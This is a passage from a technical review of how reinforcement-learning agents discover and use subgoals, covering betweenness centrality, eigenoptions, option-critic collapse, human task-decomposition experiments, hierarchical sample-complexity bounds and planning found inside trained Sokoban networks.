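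Şimşek and Barto argue that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and they measure this directly. Their measure is *betweenness centrality*. For a state v, they compute

B(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other states. The weight w(s, t) reflects how much the agent needs to make that journey. A state becomes a subgoal if it scores higher than its immediate neighbours. In the small example, with every weight equal to 1 and each pair counted once, the door scores 16 and every other state scores 0, so the door is the only subgoal.

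A good subgoal depends on the agent's tasks as well as on the map, because the tasks determine how much weight each path gets. If the tasks all stay within a single room, the 16 journeys between rooms get a weight of 0, and the door's score falls to 0. For noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. Apart from positions that allowed an immediate win, the method picked out ten positions, all of which let the agent set up a fork (two threats at once). They also built a grid in which the penalty for crossing some squares was a hundred times larger than for others. Betweenness found the low-penalty gaps between high-penalty squares, which work like doorways. Methods that divide the graph by its connections could not find them, since every square was still connected to its neighbours.

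An experiment tested whether the choice of subgoal mattered by comparing three agents: one with only single moves, one that also had options for reaching the betweenness subgoals, and one that had single moves and the same number of options for reaching random states. Each agent faced 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals on three of the test problems. The betweenness options greatly reduced the number of steps needed. The options for reaching random states sometimes helped, but much less.

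Even this measure doesn't always rank the doorway highest. In Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid, the two cells on either side of it scored highest, probably because they also lie on some routes within their own rooms. A more serious problem is that the calculation requires the complete map. Şimşek and Barto tried to avoid this by building a small map from every 1,000 moves of a random walk and keeping the states that were often local peaks in the score. This worked in two grids, where each partial map had at most a few hundred states, and they offered it only as a proof of concept.

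### Eigenoptions

Spectral methods also start from a map, but they look for the main directions in which an agent can travel across it. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, derive these directions from the *graph Laplacian*, the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of linked states and D has each state's number of links on its diagonal. Multiplying L by a list of numbers e, one for each state, gives the sum of the differences between each state's number and those of its neighbours. If the result is e multiplied by a constant, e is an *eigenvector* and the constant is its *eigenvalue*. When the eigenvalue is small, the numbers in e change slowly from one state to the next.

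In the small example, ignoring the eigenvector in which every number is the same, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue has 1 for each state in the left room, 0 for the door and −1 for each state in the right room. A state in the left room is connected to the three other states in the room, which have the same number, and to the door, whose number is lower by 1. The differences add up to 1, which is 1 times the state's own number, so the eigenvalue is 1.

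Machado and colleagues turn each eigenvector into an option by rewarding the agent for moving to states where the eigenvector's value is higher. A move from s to s′ earns e(s′) − e(s), and the option ends when no sequence of moves would bring a net gain in reward. Here the agent earns 1 for moving from the right room to the door, 1 for moving from the door into the left room, and nothing for moving within a room. The resulting *eigenoption* takes the agent from the right room to the left and stops. Reversing the eigenvector's signs gives an option that goes from left to right.

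The agent passes through the door but never stops there. The next six eigenvectors, which all have an eigenvalue of 5, distinguish states within a room. Only the last eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 9, peaks at the door, where its value is 8, compared with −1 everywhere else. Since the method selects eigenvectors with small eigenvalues first, it would choose the door last. Machado and colleagues, who used a rescaled version of the matrix, found a milder form of this effect in the four-room grid, where the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

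Eigenoptions are meant to help an agent explore, so they need not lead to doorways. If all the options lead to doorways, an agent choosing at random keeps walking from door to door and rarely gets far into a corner. In the four-room grid, adding only doorway options increased the average number of random steps between two states. The first few eigenoptions also made exploration worse, but a larger set that mixed long and short options made it much better. In tests where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, performance was best with 64 options. A good subgoal for planning may therefore be a poor one for random exploration.

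Building the full matrix is impossible in most environments. Machado and colleagues showed that the same eigenvectors can be recovered from observed changes between consecutive states, even when the agent has only a description of each state. They tried this on Atari games, using the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as the description and 25,000 observed changes. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward, close to the scores of the best learning algorithms of the time. This shows that the set contained useful behaviour, but the score is less impressive than it sounds because they examined all 1,024 options afterwards and the options could look one step ahead in the game's emulator. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) lists later methods that approximate the eigenvectors in larger problems.

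Spectral methods need no reward, so the agent can learn options before its first success. Some other reward-free methods search for states with high *empowerment*, meaning states from which the agent can reach many outcomes. However, the agent may learn dozens of options that its tasks never require.

### Learning options from the reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup took the opposite approach in their 2017 *option-critic* architecture. The designer chooses only the number of options. Each option's policy and termination condition start out more or less random, and the agent adjusts both to increase its return from the task. The agent never computes a list of subgoals, so any that emerge are the states in which it has learned to end an option.

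The agent chooses an option, acts, and keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return from being in state s with option o running. It improves the option's policy by an ordinary policy gradient. The rule for the termination condition is less familiar. When the agent arrives in state s, the option ends with probability β. If it ends, the agent chooses again and can expect V(s). The expected return on arrival is therefore

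(1 − β) Q(s, o) + β V(s)

The derivative of this value with respect to β is V(s) − Q(s, o), so training makes the option more likely to end where choosing again is worth more than continuing, and less likely where it is worth less. The learning rule therefore uses the same comparison as interruption.

It also explains why learned options tend to disappear. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, V(s) is the largest of the Q(s, o), so V(s) − Q(s, o) is never negative. Training then raises β whenever another option has a higher value, even if the values are 0.51 and 0.50. It leaves β unchanged when the current option is best, and never lowers it. Estimates fluctuate during learning, so most options will fall slightly behind at some point in most states, and each time they become more likely to end. Eventually they last a single step, and the agent is again choosing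 one action at a time. Choosing some options at random weakens this effect but doesn't give the agent a positive reason to keep long options.

In the other form of *option collapse*, one option runs for the whole episode. This can happen without estimation errors. Suppose the agent in the small example starts in the left room, γ is 0.9, and reaching a goal state in the right room gives a reward of 1. One option could go to the door and a second could go from the door to the goal, for a return of 0.9. A single option that makes both moves also returns 0.9, so the reward gives the agent no reason to divide the route at the door or anywhere else. More generally, Klissarov and colleagues note that single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. Once one option performs slightly better than the others, the agent picks it more often, so it also gets more training.

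A common remedy for options that are too short is a switching cost η, often called a *deliberation cost*. The rate becomes V(s) − η − Q(s, o), so an option ends only if the alternative is better by more than η. With η at 0.02, the option worth 0.50 continues even though another is worth 0.51. If η exceeds every difference between options that the agent meets, no option ever ends, and the second form of collapse replaces the first. The cost also doesn't identify where to switch. In the small example, it discourages a switch at the door, because the two-option route now returns less than the single option.

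Other remedies reward options for behaving differently from one another or, as in FeUdal Networks and HIRO, fix their length in advance. Both approaches prevent some kinds of collapse by adding a preference that isn't part of the task's reward.

Training on several tasks can provide a better reason for an option to end at the door. Suppose the agent must travel from the left room to each of the four states in the right room, and that the options' policies take only the current state as input, not the task. One option can take the agent to the door on all four tasks, but it can't go further because the routes separate there and the correct next move depends on the task. It therefore returns control to the policy over options, which does receive the task as input. If the options also received the task, this reason to end at the door would disappear, since one option could again cover every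 route.

None of this helps if the agent never finds the reward. Machado and colleagues object to reward-driven discovery in general because an agent that is very unlikely to reach the first reward through single actions is just as unlikely to develop the options that would make it reachable.

### What makes a decomposition good

These methods define a good subgoal in different ways, so a standard independent of them would help. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the best set of subtasks is the one that makes the solutions to a given collection of tasks easiest to find by trial and error.

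They treat each possible division of the map as a statistical model and calculate the probability that policies drawn at random from that model would solve every task. A simplified example shows how this favors useful options. Ten tasks begin with the same three moves to a doorway, and each state offers four moves. Without options, the agent must get 30 choices right, which takes 60 bits of information. With an option for reaching the doorway, it must learn the three moves once, which takes 6 bits, and then select the option from five possibilities on each task, which takes about 23 more, for a total of about 29 bits. If the extra option instead leads to a useless corner, the agent still has to make all 30 choices, now from five possibilities each, and the total rises to about 70 bits.

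Solway and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated four-room grid, where options that led to doorways made learning much faster and options that led to corners made it slower than learning without options. The division with the highest score separated the rooms at the doorways. The researchers prove that such a division also minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find a solution and gives the shortest description of the solutions. The proof applies to any collection of tasks, but the examples assume that the agent must travel between every pair of states.

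They then tested whether people divide tasks in this way. In the first experiment, 40 people learned a town of ten locations by memorizing each location's three neighbours, without seeing a map. Before making deliveries, they chose a location for a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere. Participants picked the two locations at the town's bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others, after an adjustment for chance. Every location had three neighbours and appeared about equally often in training, so differences in these could not explain the preference.

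The other experiments tested for hierarchical planning without using a bus stop as a prompt. Ten people learned a 19-location town, this time with a map, and had to name places on the shortest route between two points. They tended to name the bottleneck first, even when any order was allowed. In a third experiment, 21 people judged whether a route passed through a given location, and their correct answers came faster when that location was the bottleneck. A fourth used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between posts. Some problems had two solutions of equal length, one of which crossed more of the boundaries in the best division. Of 35 people, 17 usually chose the solution with fewer crossings and seven usually chose the other.

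These samples are small, and most theories agree on the towns' obvious bottlenecks. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, wanted cases where the theories disagree. Their own theory also accounts for the computation needed to plan. For each subgoal, it adds the length of the route to it and the time a planning algorithm takes to find that route. The best set of subgoals minimizes the total, averaged over the tasks.

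Suppose a planner considers three moves at each step and the goal is eight moves away. It may have to examine 3⁸, or 6,561, routes. With a subgoal halfway there, it searches for two routes of four moves each, which means examining about 2 × 3⁴, or 162, routes. If the subgoal lengthens the journey to ten moves, five on each side, the planner still examines only about 2 × 3⁵, or 486. If examining a route takes as much effort as taking a step, the detour saves far more effort than its two extra steps add. An agent can therefore benefit from subgoals even on a task it will never repeat, which Solway's account of reuse doesn't cover.

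How much a subgoal helps depends on how the agent plans. Correa and colleagues found that a halfway subgoal reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. They compared the theories on all 11,117 connected maps with eight locations. Under *iterative deepening*, a search that tries all short routes before longer ones, the best subgoals closely matched the locations with high betweenness.

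The human test used 30 maps drawn at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough to be included. The locations were arranged randomly in a circle, so distances on the screen did not help with navigation, and participants could see only the links from their current location during a journey. After 30 longer journeys, mixed with short ones to even out how often each location came up, participants answered questions about which locations they would use as subgoals. The table shows how much better than random choice several theories predicted the answers when the question asked for a subgoal directly. Higher numbers mean a better fit.

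| Basis for choosing subgoals | Improvement in fit (likelihood-ratio statistic) |
|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 |
| Route length plus planning time, iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Route length plus planning time, breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| The best division according to Solway and colleagues | 3,930 |
| How often the participant had visited the location | 3,223 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
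| Route length plus planning time, random walk | 687 |

Betweenness also did best on the other two questions and at predicting which of several equally short routes people had taken. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for finding subgoals that reduce planning. Solway's theory scored low partly because it divides a map into regions and doesn't specify which side of a boundary a subgoal is on. The instructions told participants that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would choose any unprompted. It also relied mostly on what people reported after their journeys, but the reports had some connection with behaviour, since people who more often named subgoals had taken somewhat shorter routes.

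### The prediction for language agents

These results suggest that subgoals should form at bottlenecks shared by many tasks. For a language agent that repairs software, getting the test suite to run might be such a bottleneck, because most repairs include this step whatever the fault. A step used in only one repair would be a weaker candidate for a subgoal, though it might still reduce the amount of planning.

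The results also suggest that outcome reward alone should often fail to produce subgoals. A route gets the same return whether or not the agent divides it, and the return usually doesn't depend on how much planning the agent does unless a designer penalizes tokens or time. In the option-critic example, having several tasks made the door a natural stopping place only because the options had no access to the task. A language agent usually has access to its task throughout, so it lacks this incentive to form subgoals. Some networks may acquire subgoals without any of these aids, but the argument from reward gives no general reason to expect it.

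A fair test has to account for pretraining, since a model may name the door in a maze as a subgoal only because people do. The clearest evidence would come from using unfamiliar maps with arbitrary names, like those of Correa and colleagues, and comparing the same model before and after training on outcomes. The prediction is about whether the agent organizes its behaviour around the door, for example by planning as far as the door first and using the same route to it on tasks that diverge afterwards. A rise in value near the door would not be enough evidence, since states closer to the goal have higher values even under a flat policy.

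## When subgoals make learning faster, and when they slow it

Discovering subgoals takes experience and computation, which an agent recovers only if the subgoals then speed up learning. The speedup can be large. Suppose a task takes 24 actions, each chosen from two options, and only one sequence works. The agent has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences to search. If it instead has five reliable skills, each six actions long, and some sequence of four skills solves the task, it has only 5⁴, or 625, sequences to search, about 27,000 times fewer.

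### What the arithmetic assumes

The comparison assumes that the right skills already exist. Six binary actions can form 64 sequences, and the five skills are among them. If all 64 were skills, the agent would again have 64⁴, or 16.8 million, combinations. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a hierarchical policy needs more data than a flat one when its skills have to cover every possible sequence of single actions.

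It also assumes that some combination of the skills solves the task. If each skill is a fixed sequence, the five skills can produce only 625 of the 16.8 million possible sequences. A solution picked at random has a one in 27,000 chance of being among those 625, so the loss of coverage exactly matches the saving.

How long the skills take to learn depends on when the agent is rewarded. An agent that gets a reward for completing each skill needs to try at most 64 sequences per skill, or 320 in all, before it searches the 625 combinations. If only the whole task earns a reward, the agent cannot tell which six-action sequences to keep until it has solved the task. Unreliable skills also slow the search. If each skill works half the time, the correct combination succeeds once in 16 attempts, and an agent choosing at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average instead of 625.

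The computation needed to learn skills can be spread across the tasks that reuse them. In *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) calculate that learning to reach each of N places on a ring takes about N² rounds of computation without a hierarchy and about N log N with one. They also calculate that learning to reach only one of those places takes about N rounds without a hierarchy.

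Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the effect on exploration from the effect on learning from experience. They study deterministic tasks with a reward only at the goal. Their measure of learning difficulty is the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. Their measure of exploration difficulty depends on how likely random choices are to reach the goal. In the example, the agent might keep its two single actions and add skills to them:

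| Available actions | Learning difficulty | Average random attempts to find the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 single actions | 2 × 24 = 48 | 16.8 million |
| 2 single actions and 5 skills | 7 × 4 = 28 | about 2,400 |
| 2 single actions and 22 skills | 24 × 4 = 96 | about 332,000 |

Five skills make exploration about 7,000 times easier but reduce the difficulty of learning from experience by less than half. With 22 skills, exploration is about 50 times easier than with none, but learning from experience is twice as hard because the agent has many more choices to evaluate. Li and colleagues prove that there are environments where skills help exploration more than learning. They also construct environments in which adding any set of fixed action sequences makes exploration harder, because the solutions look like random sequences and have no common parts to reuse.

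One study tested 31 sets of fixed action sequences in each of four small environments, including a sliding puzzle and a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The best set tended to help more where solutions had more repeated structure. Four environments are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern was similar for all four learning algorithms.

### Why hierarchy worked on simulated robots

In 2019, some of the best evidence for hierarchy came from HIRO's success with simulated robots. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied the reason for this success on four tasks in which a four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside or push a small block to a target.

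A manager's choices last longer than single actions and are more meaningful, since the manager picks a position to reach instead of a set of forces at the joints. Either difference could make it easier to learn from the same experience, or could lead the agent to collect better experience. Earlier work had usually claimed these benefits together.

HIRO's manager set a new subgoal every ten steps and learned from ten-step stretches of experience. Nachum and colleagues varied the two lengths separately. Learning from stretches longer than a single step was crucial on two tasks, but lengthening them further brought no clear gain. Keeping each subgoal for longer during exploration tended to help on three tasks. But an agent that changed its subgoal at every step often made real progress, so how long each subgoal lasted could not explain the whole advantage over flat policies.

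Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, taking 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. If the manager's choices made learning easier, the shadow should have fallen behind even with good data. But once its updates added up rewards over three steps, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat agent that also used multi-step rewards but had only its own experience made almost no progress, so the shadow's success came largely from the hierarchical agent's data.

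Finally, they built two agents that explored somewhat like a hierarchy but had no manager. One, Explore & Exploit, switched at random between a flat policy trained on the task's reward and another trained to reach random positions. The other, Switching Ensemble, switched at random among five flat policies, all trained on the task's reward. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the task of pushing a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on the task with the obstacle. Both agents usually did better when they kept the same policy for several steps before switching.

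Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration. Subgoals still played a part, because Explore & Exploit practised reaching positions that the researchers had specified in coordinates suited to the tasks. But the agents could often do without the manager's learned choice of subgoal. Keeping the policies in separate networks also helped, since combining them into one made both the hierarchical agent and its flat imitators worse. The experiments covered one type of robot and subgoals of fixed duration, and they didn't test whether the learned behaviour was useful on other tasks.

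### Options that keep an agent away from the goal

If subgoals work mainly by changing how an agent explores, badly placed ones should make exploration worse. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, had already found this in the four-room grid that Sutton and colleagues used to introduce options. Agents started in the upper left room, and the goal was near the corner of the lower right one. An agent that had four perfect options from the beginning, one for walking to each doorway, in addition to its four ordinary moves, learned more slowly than an agent with no options.

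Before the first success, every choice has an estimated value of zero, so the agent chooses at random. Each time it picks an option, it walks back to a doorway. The doorways are at least five steps from the goal, so the agent has to make at least five ordinary moves in a row to reach the goal. About half of its choices are options, so only about one in 32 runs of five choices contains no option, and those five moves must also go in the right direction. The agent in this experiment could interrupt its options, but this did not help while all the values were equal.

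The same options helped when their use was restricted in either of two ways. One agent received them only after 20 episodes, when it had learned something about where the goal was, and then quickly reached the best policy. Another had them from the start but couldn't use them in the room with the goal. It learned faster than the agent without options, but the restriction relied on the designers knowing where the goal was.

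Jong and colleagues also tried *optimistic initialization*, in which the agent starts with high estimates for all actions and lowers them as it gains experience. This makes exploration systematic, and it removed both the harm and the benefit of options. Even an agent with an option that led straight to the goal learned no faster, because it still had to try the alternatives in every state before it could rule them out.

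Some of the gains that researchers had attributed to discovered subgoals may have come from replaying stored experience, which most discovery methods at the time used to train their options. In a further experiment, Jong and colleagues gave one agent doorway options trained by replay after 20 episodes, and its performance improved markedly. A second agent had no options but used the same number of replay updates to improve its ordinary value estimates, and it improved just as much.

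### How a fixed hierarchy excludes the best policy

Removing the ordinary moves stops them from competing with the options, but an agent with only doorway options can't reach a goal in the middle of a room. Jong and colleagues got good results by letting the agent use only options when it was outside the goal's room and only ordinary moves when it was inside, which again required the designers to know where the goal was.

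A hierarchy can also limit the agent to a worse route to the goal. Suppose the direct route takes ten moves, but every available plan passes through a subgoal that lengthens the route to fourteen, and γ is 0.9. With a reward of 1 on the last move, the value of the starting state falls by about a third, from 0.9⁹, or 0.387, to 0.9¹³, or 0.254. More training can't recover this loss unless the agent can change the hierarchy.

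Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal point out in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that even the best hierarchical policy may be suboptimal if the agent can't interrupt its subgoals. The skills can also be too rigid. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill, which saves a robot from learning the movements itself but may fail on a stuck door that has to be pushed and jiggled.

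*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an upper bound on this loss. In the simplest case, where each subgoal lasts a single step, the loss is small if every action has a subgoal that would lead the worker to nearly the same next state. This requires a rich set of subgoals, but the saving in search depends on having few.

### The theory of learning both levels at once

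Many theoretical guarantees assume that the agent starts with good options. Guarantees are rarer when the manager and worker learn together, as they do in HIRO. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (July 2026) gave an explicit bound on the *sample complexity* for this case in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*. Sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can return, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

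The main example is a grid of rooms. The manager chooses an exit, and a worker has a fixed number of steps to reach it. Moves have the same effects in every room, and the algorithm is given this fact from the start, so it can pool experience from all the rooms to estimate where each move leads. It uses these estimates to calculate the workers' policies and where each worker is likely to end up. The manager uses these likely end points to choose exits. Where the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm assumes the best plausible outcome, which leads it to explore.

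Two conditions are sufficient for this to work:

- A worker that scores almost as well as possible on its own subgoal must end up in almost the same places as the best worker.
- It must also collect almost the same amount of the task's real reward on the way.

The first condition fails if a worker earns 1 for leaving by the correct exit and 0.99 for leaving by another. A worker that always takes the wrong exit is then within 0.01 of the best score but puts the manager in the wrong room. The condition allows a worker that close to the best score to shift at most 1% of the probability to different end positions. The second condition fails if the room contains coins that count towards the task but not towards the worker's subgoal. Two workers may be equally good at reaching the exit but collect different numbers of coins, so that command has no single value to the manager. Every example that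 Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy both conditions has a best worker that always finishes in one particular state.

The next table gives the bounds for the hierarchical algorithm and for a flat algorithm of the same type. The environment has R rooms with C positions each and A possible moves. The manager gives m commands per episode, and each lasts n steps. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. "Sparse reward" means that the total reward in an episode, and in each worker's subproblem, is at most 1.

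| Type of task | Flat bound | Hierarchical bound | Hierarchical bound divided by flat bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rewards | RCAm⁴n⁴/ε² | CAm⁴n⁶/ε² | n²/R |
| Sparse reward | RCAm²n²/ε² | CAm²n²/ε² | 1/R |

With 100 rooms and a sparse reward, the hierarchical bound is 100 times smaller. With general rewards, the comparison depends on how long each command lasts. The hierarchical bound is four times smaller when commands last 5 steps each and four times larger when they last 20.

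These are upper limits for two particular algorithms, so they don't prove that every flat method must be slower. The algorithms also have different targets, because the best hierarchical policy usually differs from the best flat one. Only the hierarchical algorithm uses the fact that the rooms work alike. Jonsson and colleagues cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues, whose algorithm obtained a similar reduction by exploiting repeated structure without learning a hierarchical policy. Much of the reduction may therefore come from sharing experience between similar places, which a flat agent could also do if it recognized the similarity.

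In experiments with 3-by-3 rooms, the flat algorithm became too slow to run when the grid reached 11 by 11 rooms, while the hierarchical one ran on grids of up to 18 by 18. The number of episodes the hierarchical algorithm needed before stopping grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. With only a few rooms, it found a good enough policy in fewer episodes than the flat algorithm but took longer to confirm that the policy was good enough.

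The upper bound of Jonsson and colleagues conflicts with an earlier result by Robert and colleagues, who derived a minimum for any algorithm of this kind. With K subgoals, that minimum is the larger of CKAn²/ε² and RKm²/ε². It grows with the number of rooms but the upper bound doesn't, so with enough rooms the supposed minimum exceeds the upper bound.

Jonsson and colleagues attribute the conflict to different assumptions. They argue that the first expression includes the factor K because Robert and colleagues didn't assume that all subproblems have the same dynamics. They believe the second expression applies only if the manager must learn the effects of its commands by trying them. Robert and colleagues derived it by applying a known minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning to the manager's level, as if that level were a separate unknown environment. In the newer algorithm, the effects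 of the commands can already be worked out from knowledge of the worker's moves.

Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025), who include the three researchers behind the disputed minimum, say in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the minimum need not apply when the reward is sparse and the agent knows where each exit leads. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* still cited the older result in October 2026 for the sample complexity of a hierarchical policy.

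Drappo and colleagues also compare their method with a general lower bound for flat learners. Ignoring constants, they expect hierarchy to do better when the total number of states exceeds the product of three numbers: the number of distinct room types, the size of the largest room, and the largest number of exits. Suppose a flat task has 2,500 states, divided into 100 rooms with 25 cells and four exits each. Counting the exits, a room has 29 states, so if all the rooms are alike, the product is 1 × 29 × 4, or 116, and hierarchy should help a great deal. With 25 types of room, the product is 2,900, and the expected advantage disappears. The comparison assumes that the best hierarchical policy is also the best overall.

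### The prediction about speed

In several of these experiments, the advantage of hierarchy depended on how hard the task was for a flat agent. Drappo and colleagues saw no advantage with one room before the goal room, but an advantage appeared and grew as they added rooms. Robert and colleagues found little improvement in mazes of 4 or 16 rooms, but a large improvement in much bigger mazes of up to 1,024 rooms. Explicit subgoals should therefore help language agents most when exploration or competence limits them, and little when a flat policy already succeeds.

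Pretraining gives a language agent many of the skills assumed in the opening example. A model that can already find a file, edit it and run a test chooses among a few useful behaviours. Whether it also needs explicit subgoals should depend on how reliably it can combine those behaviours. Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent completes each with a probability of 0.3 once it has completed the one before. It then solves the whole task in 0.8% of attempts, and only about 12% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success. GRPO learns nothing from the other groups if only the final outcome is rewarded. If completing the first stage also earned a reward, more than 99% of groups would contain at least one rewarded attempt.

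If the agent completes each stage with probability 0.95, it solves the task in 81% of attempts, and about 96% of groups contain both successes and failures. Outcome rewards then provide plenty of information, so rewarding each stage should add much less. Subgoals could slow such an agent down if it spends tokens on a plan it doesn't need or has to follow one that rules out a shorter solution.

To test the prediction, researchers could sort tasks by how often the flat agent succeeds and then add explicit subgoals, or they could remove planning from a coding agent that normally has it. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, so the comparison should also include the fraction of failures removed and the training or computation needed to reach a given success rate. The flat agent needs the same number of training episodes and tokens, and equally good experience.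 Otherwise, researchers could repeat the mistake that Jong and colleagues identified and credit subgoals with a gain that came from extra training. Equally large savings in training or computation on tasks that the flat agent already solves reliably would count against the prediction.

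## Subgoals that form inside networks without being built in

The work on discovery led to the predictions that subgoals should form at bottlenecks that many tasks share and that outcome reward alone should often fail to produce them. Networks that weren't designed to have subgoals are a good place to test this. Any subgoals they have are implicit, and although a probe can find information about them in the activations, it can't show whether the network uses that information. To find out, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. If it does, the activations at that place can affect what the network does, but a failure may only mean that the researchers edited the wrong place.

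### A preference for bottlenecks

In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) tested whether a network acquires the human preference for bottlenecks just by learning to find short routes. They used the 30 eight-location maps from the human experiment by Correa and colleagues, plus 50 random maps with 15 locations. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, received a map label, a start and a goal, and learned to output a shortest route. Li and McClelland trained them on 75% of the possible journeys and tested them on the longer journeys among the rest. A network that wrote the route one location at a time got 80% of these routes completely right. Another, which filled in the blanks in any order, got 98%, but it had the advantage of being given the number of stops.

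The main test used journeys with several equally short routes. The researchers had picked among these routes at random during training, so the examples didn't favour any of them. The networks still chose the route with the highest average betweenness more often than chance. Betweenness also predicted their choices better than the number of neighbours did. The effect was small, partly because the same routes tend to score highly on both measures, but it appeared in all four training runs.

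The preference probably arises because a bottleneck lies on the best routes for many journeys, so a network that hasn't yet learned a particular route can often correctly predict that it includes the bottleneck. This would explain why the preference rose sharply early in training, when the networks also put bottlenecks into routes where they didn't belong. The preference then fell as the networks learned the individual routes, and settled somewhat above chance.

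Two controls help narrow down the cause. In one, Li and McClelland added short filler journeys to even out how often each location appeared in training, and the preference remained. In the other, they trained networks on different kinds of route. Networks that learned random routes between the start and the goal didn't develop the preference, even though they sometimes produced a shortest route. Networks that learned *Hamiltonian* routes, which visit every location exactly once, didn't develop it either. The preference therefore required learning efficient routes, not just the map.

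The researchers also tested the networks on new maps, replacing each map's label with a list of its links. The network that wrote routes in order solved over 60% of the longer problems and still favoured bottlenecks, even though it can't have memorized where they were. The network that filled in blanks solved less than 20%.

A network can favour routes through a bottleneck without having the bottleneck as a subgoal. People in the experiment by Solway and colleagues tended to name the bottleneck first, but the network that could fill in the blanks in any order usually filled it in midway through. From the start, its predictions placed the bottleneck somewhere on the route with fairly high confidence, so only the position may have been uncertain. In the other network, probes could identify the goal throughout the journey but found little information about the stops after the next one, so that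 network probably wasn't planning as far as the bottleneck first. Both networks learned by copying correct routes. Li and McClelland suggest that discounted rewards could teach people the same preference by making short routes more valuable, but their experiments didn't include rewards.

### Plans learned from reward

The best evidence that reward can produce plans inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but they did give it a structure that suits planning, with a memory laid out like the board and three rounds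 of computation before each move.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first used probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Each probe used only the activations at that square and did far better than a similar probe that used the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the network was improving its plan.

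To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of the same size in random directions.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random edit |
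|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits' results varied widely, but the real edits were more successful in every layer. The researchers also examined the network at many points early in training and found that it benefited reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could read its plans well.

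*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds its routes. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent future moves. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

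The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative number, which the same connections carry back along the route. This wipes out the last few steps and allows another route to form. The researchers checked their account by using it to improve the network. After they made the route-extending connections 1.4 times stronger, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

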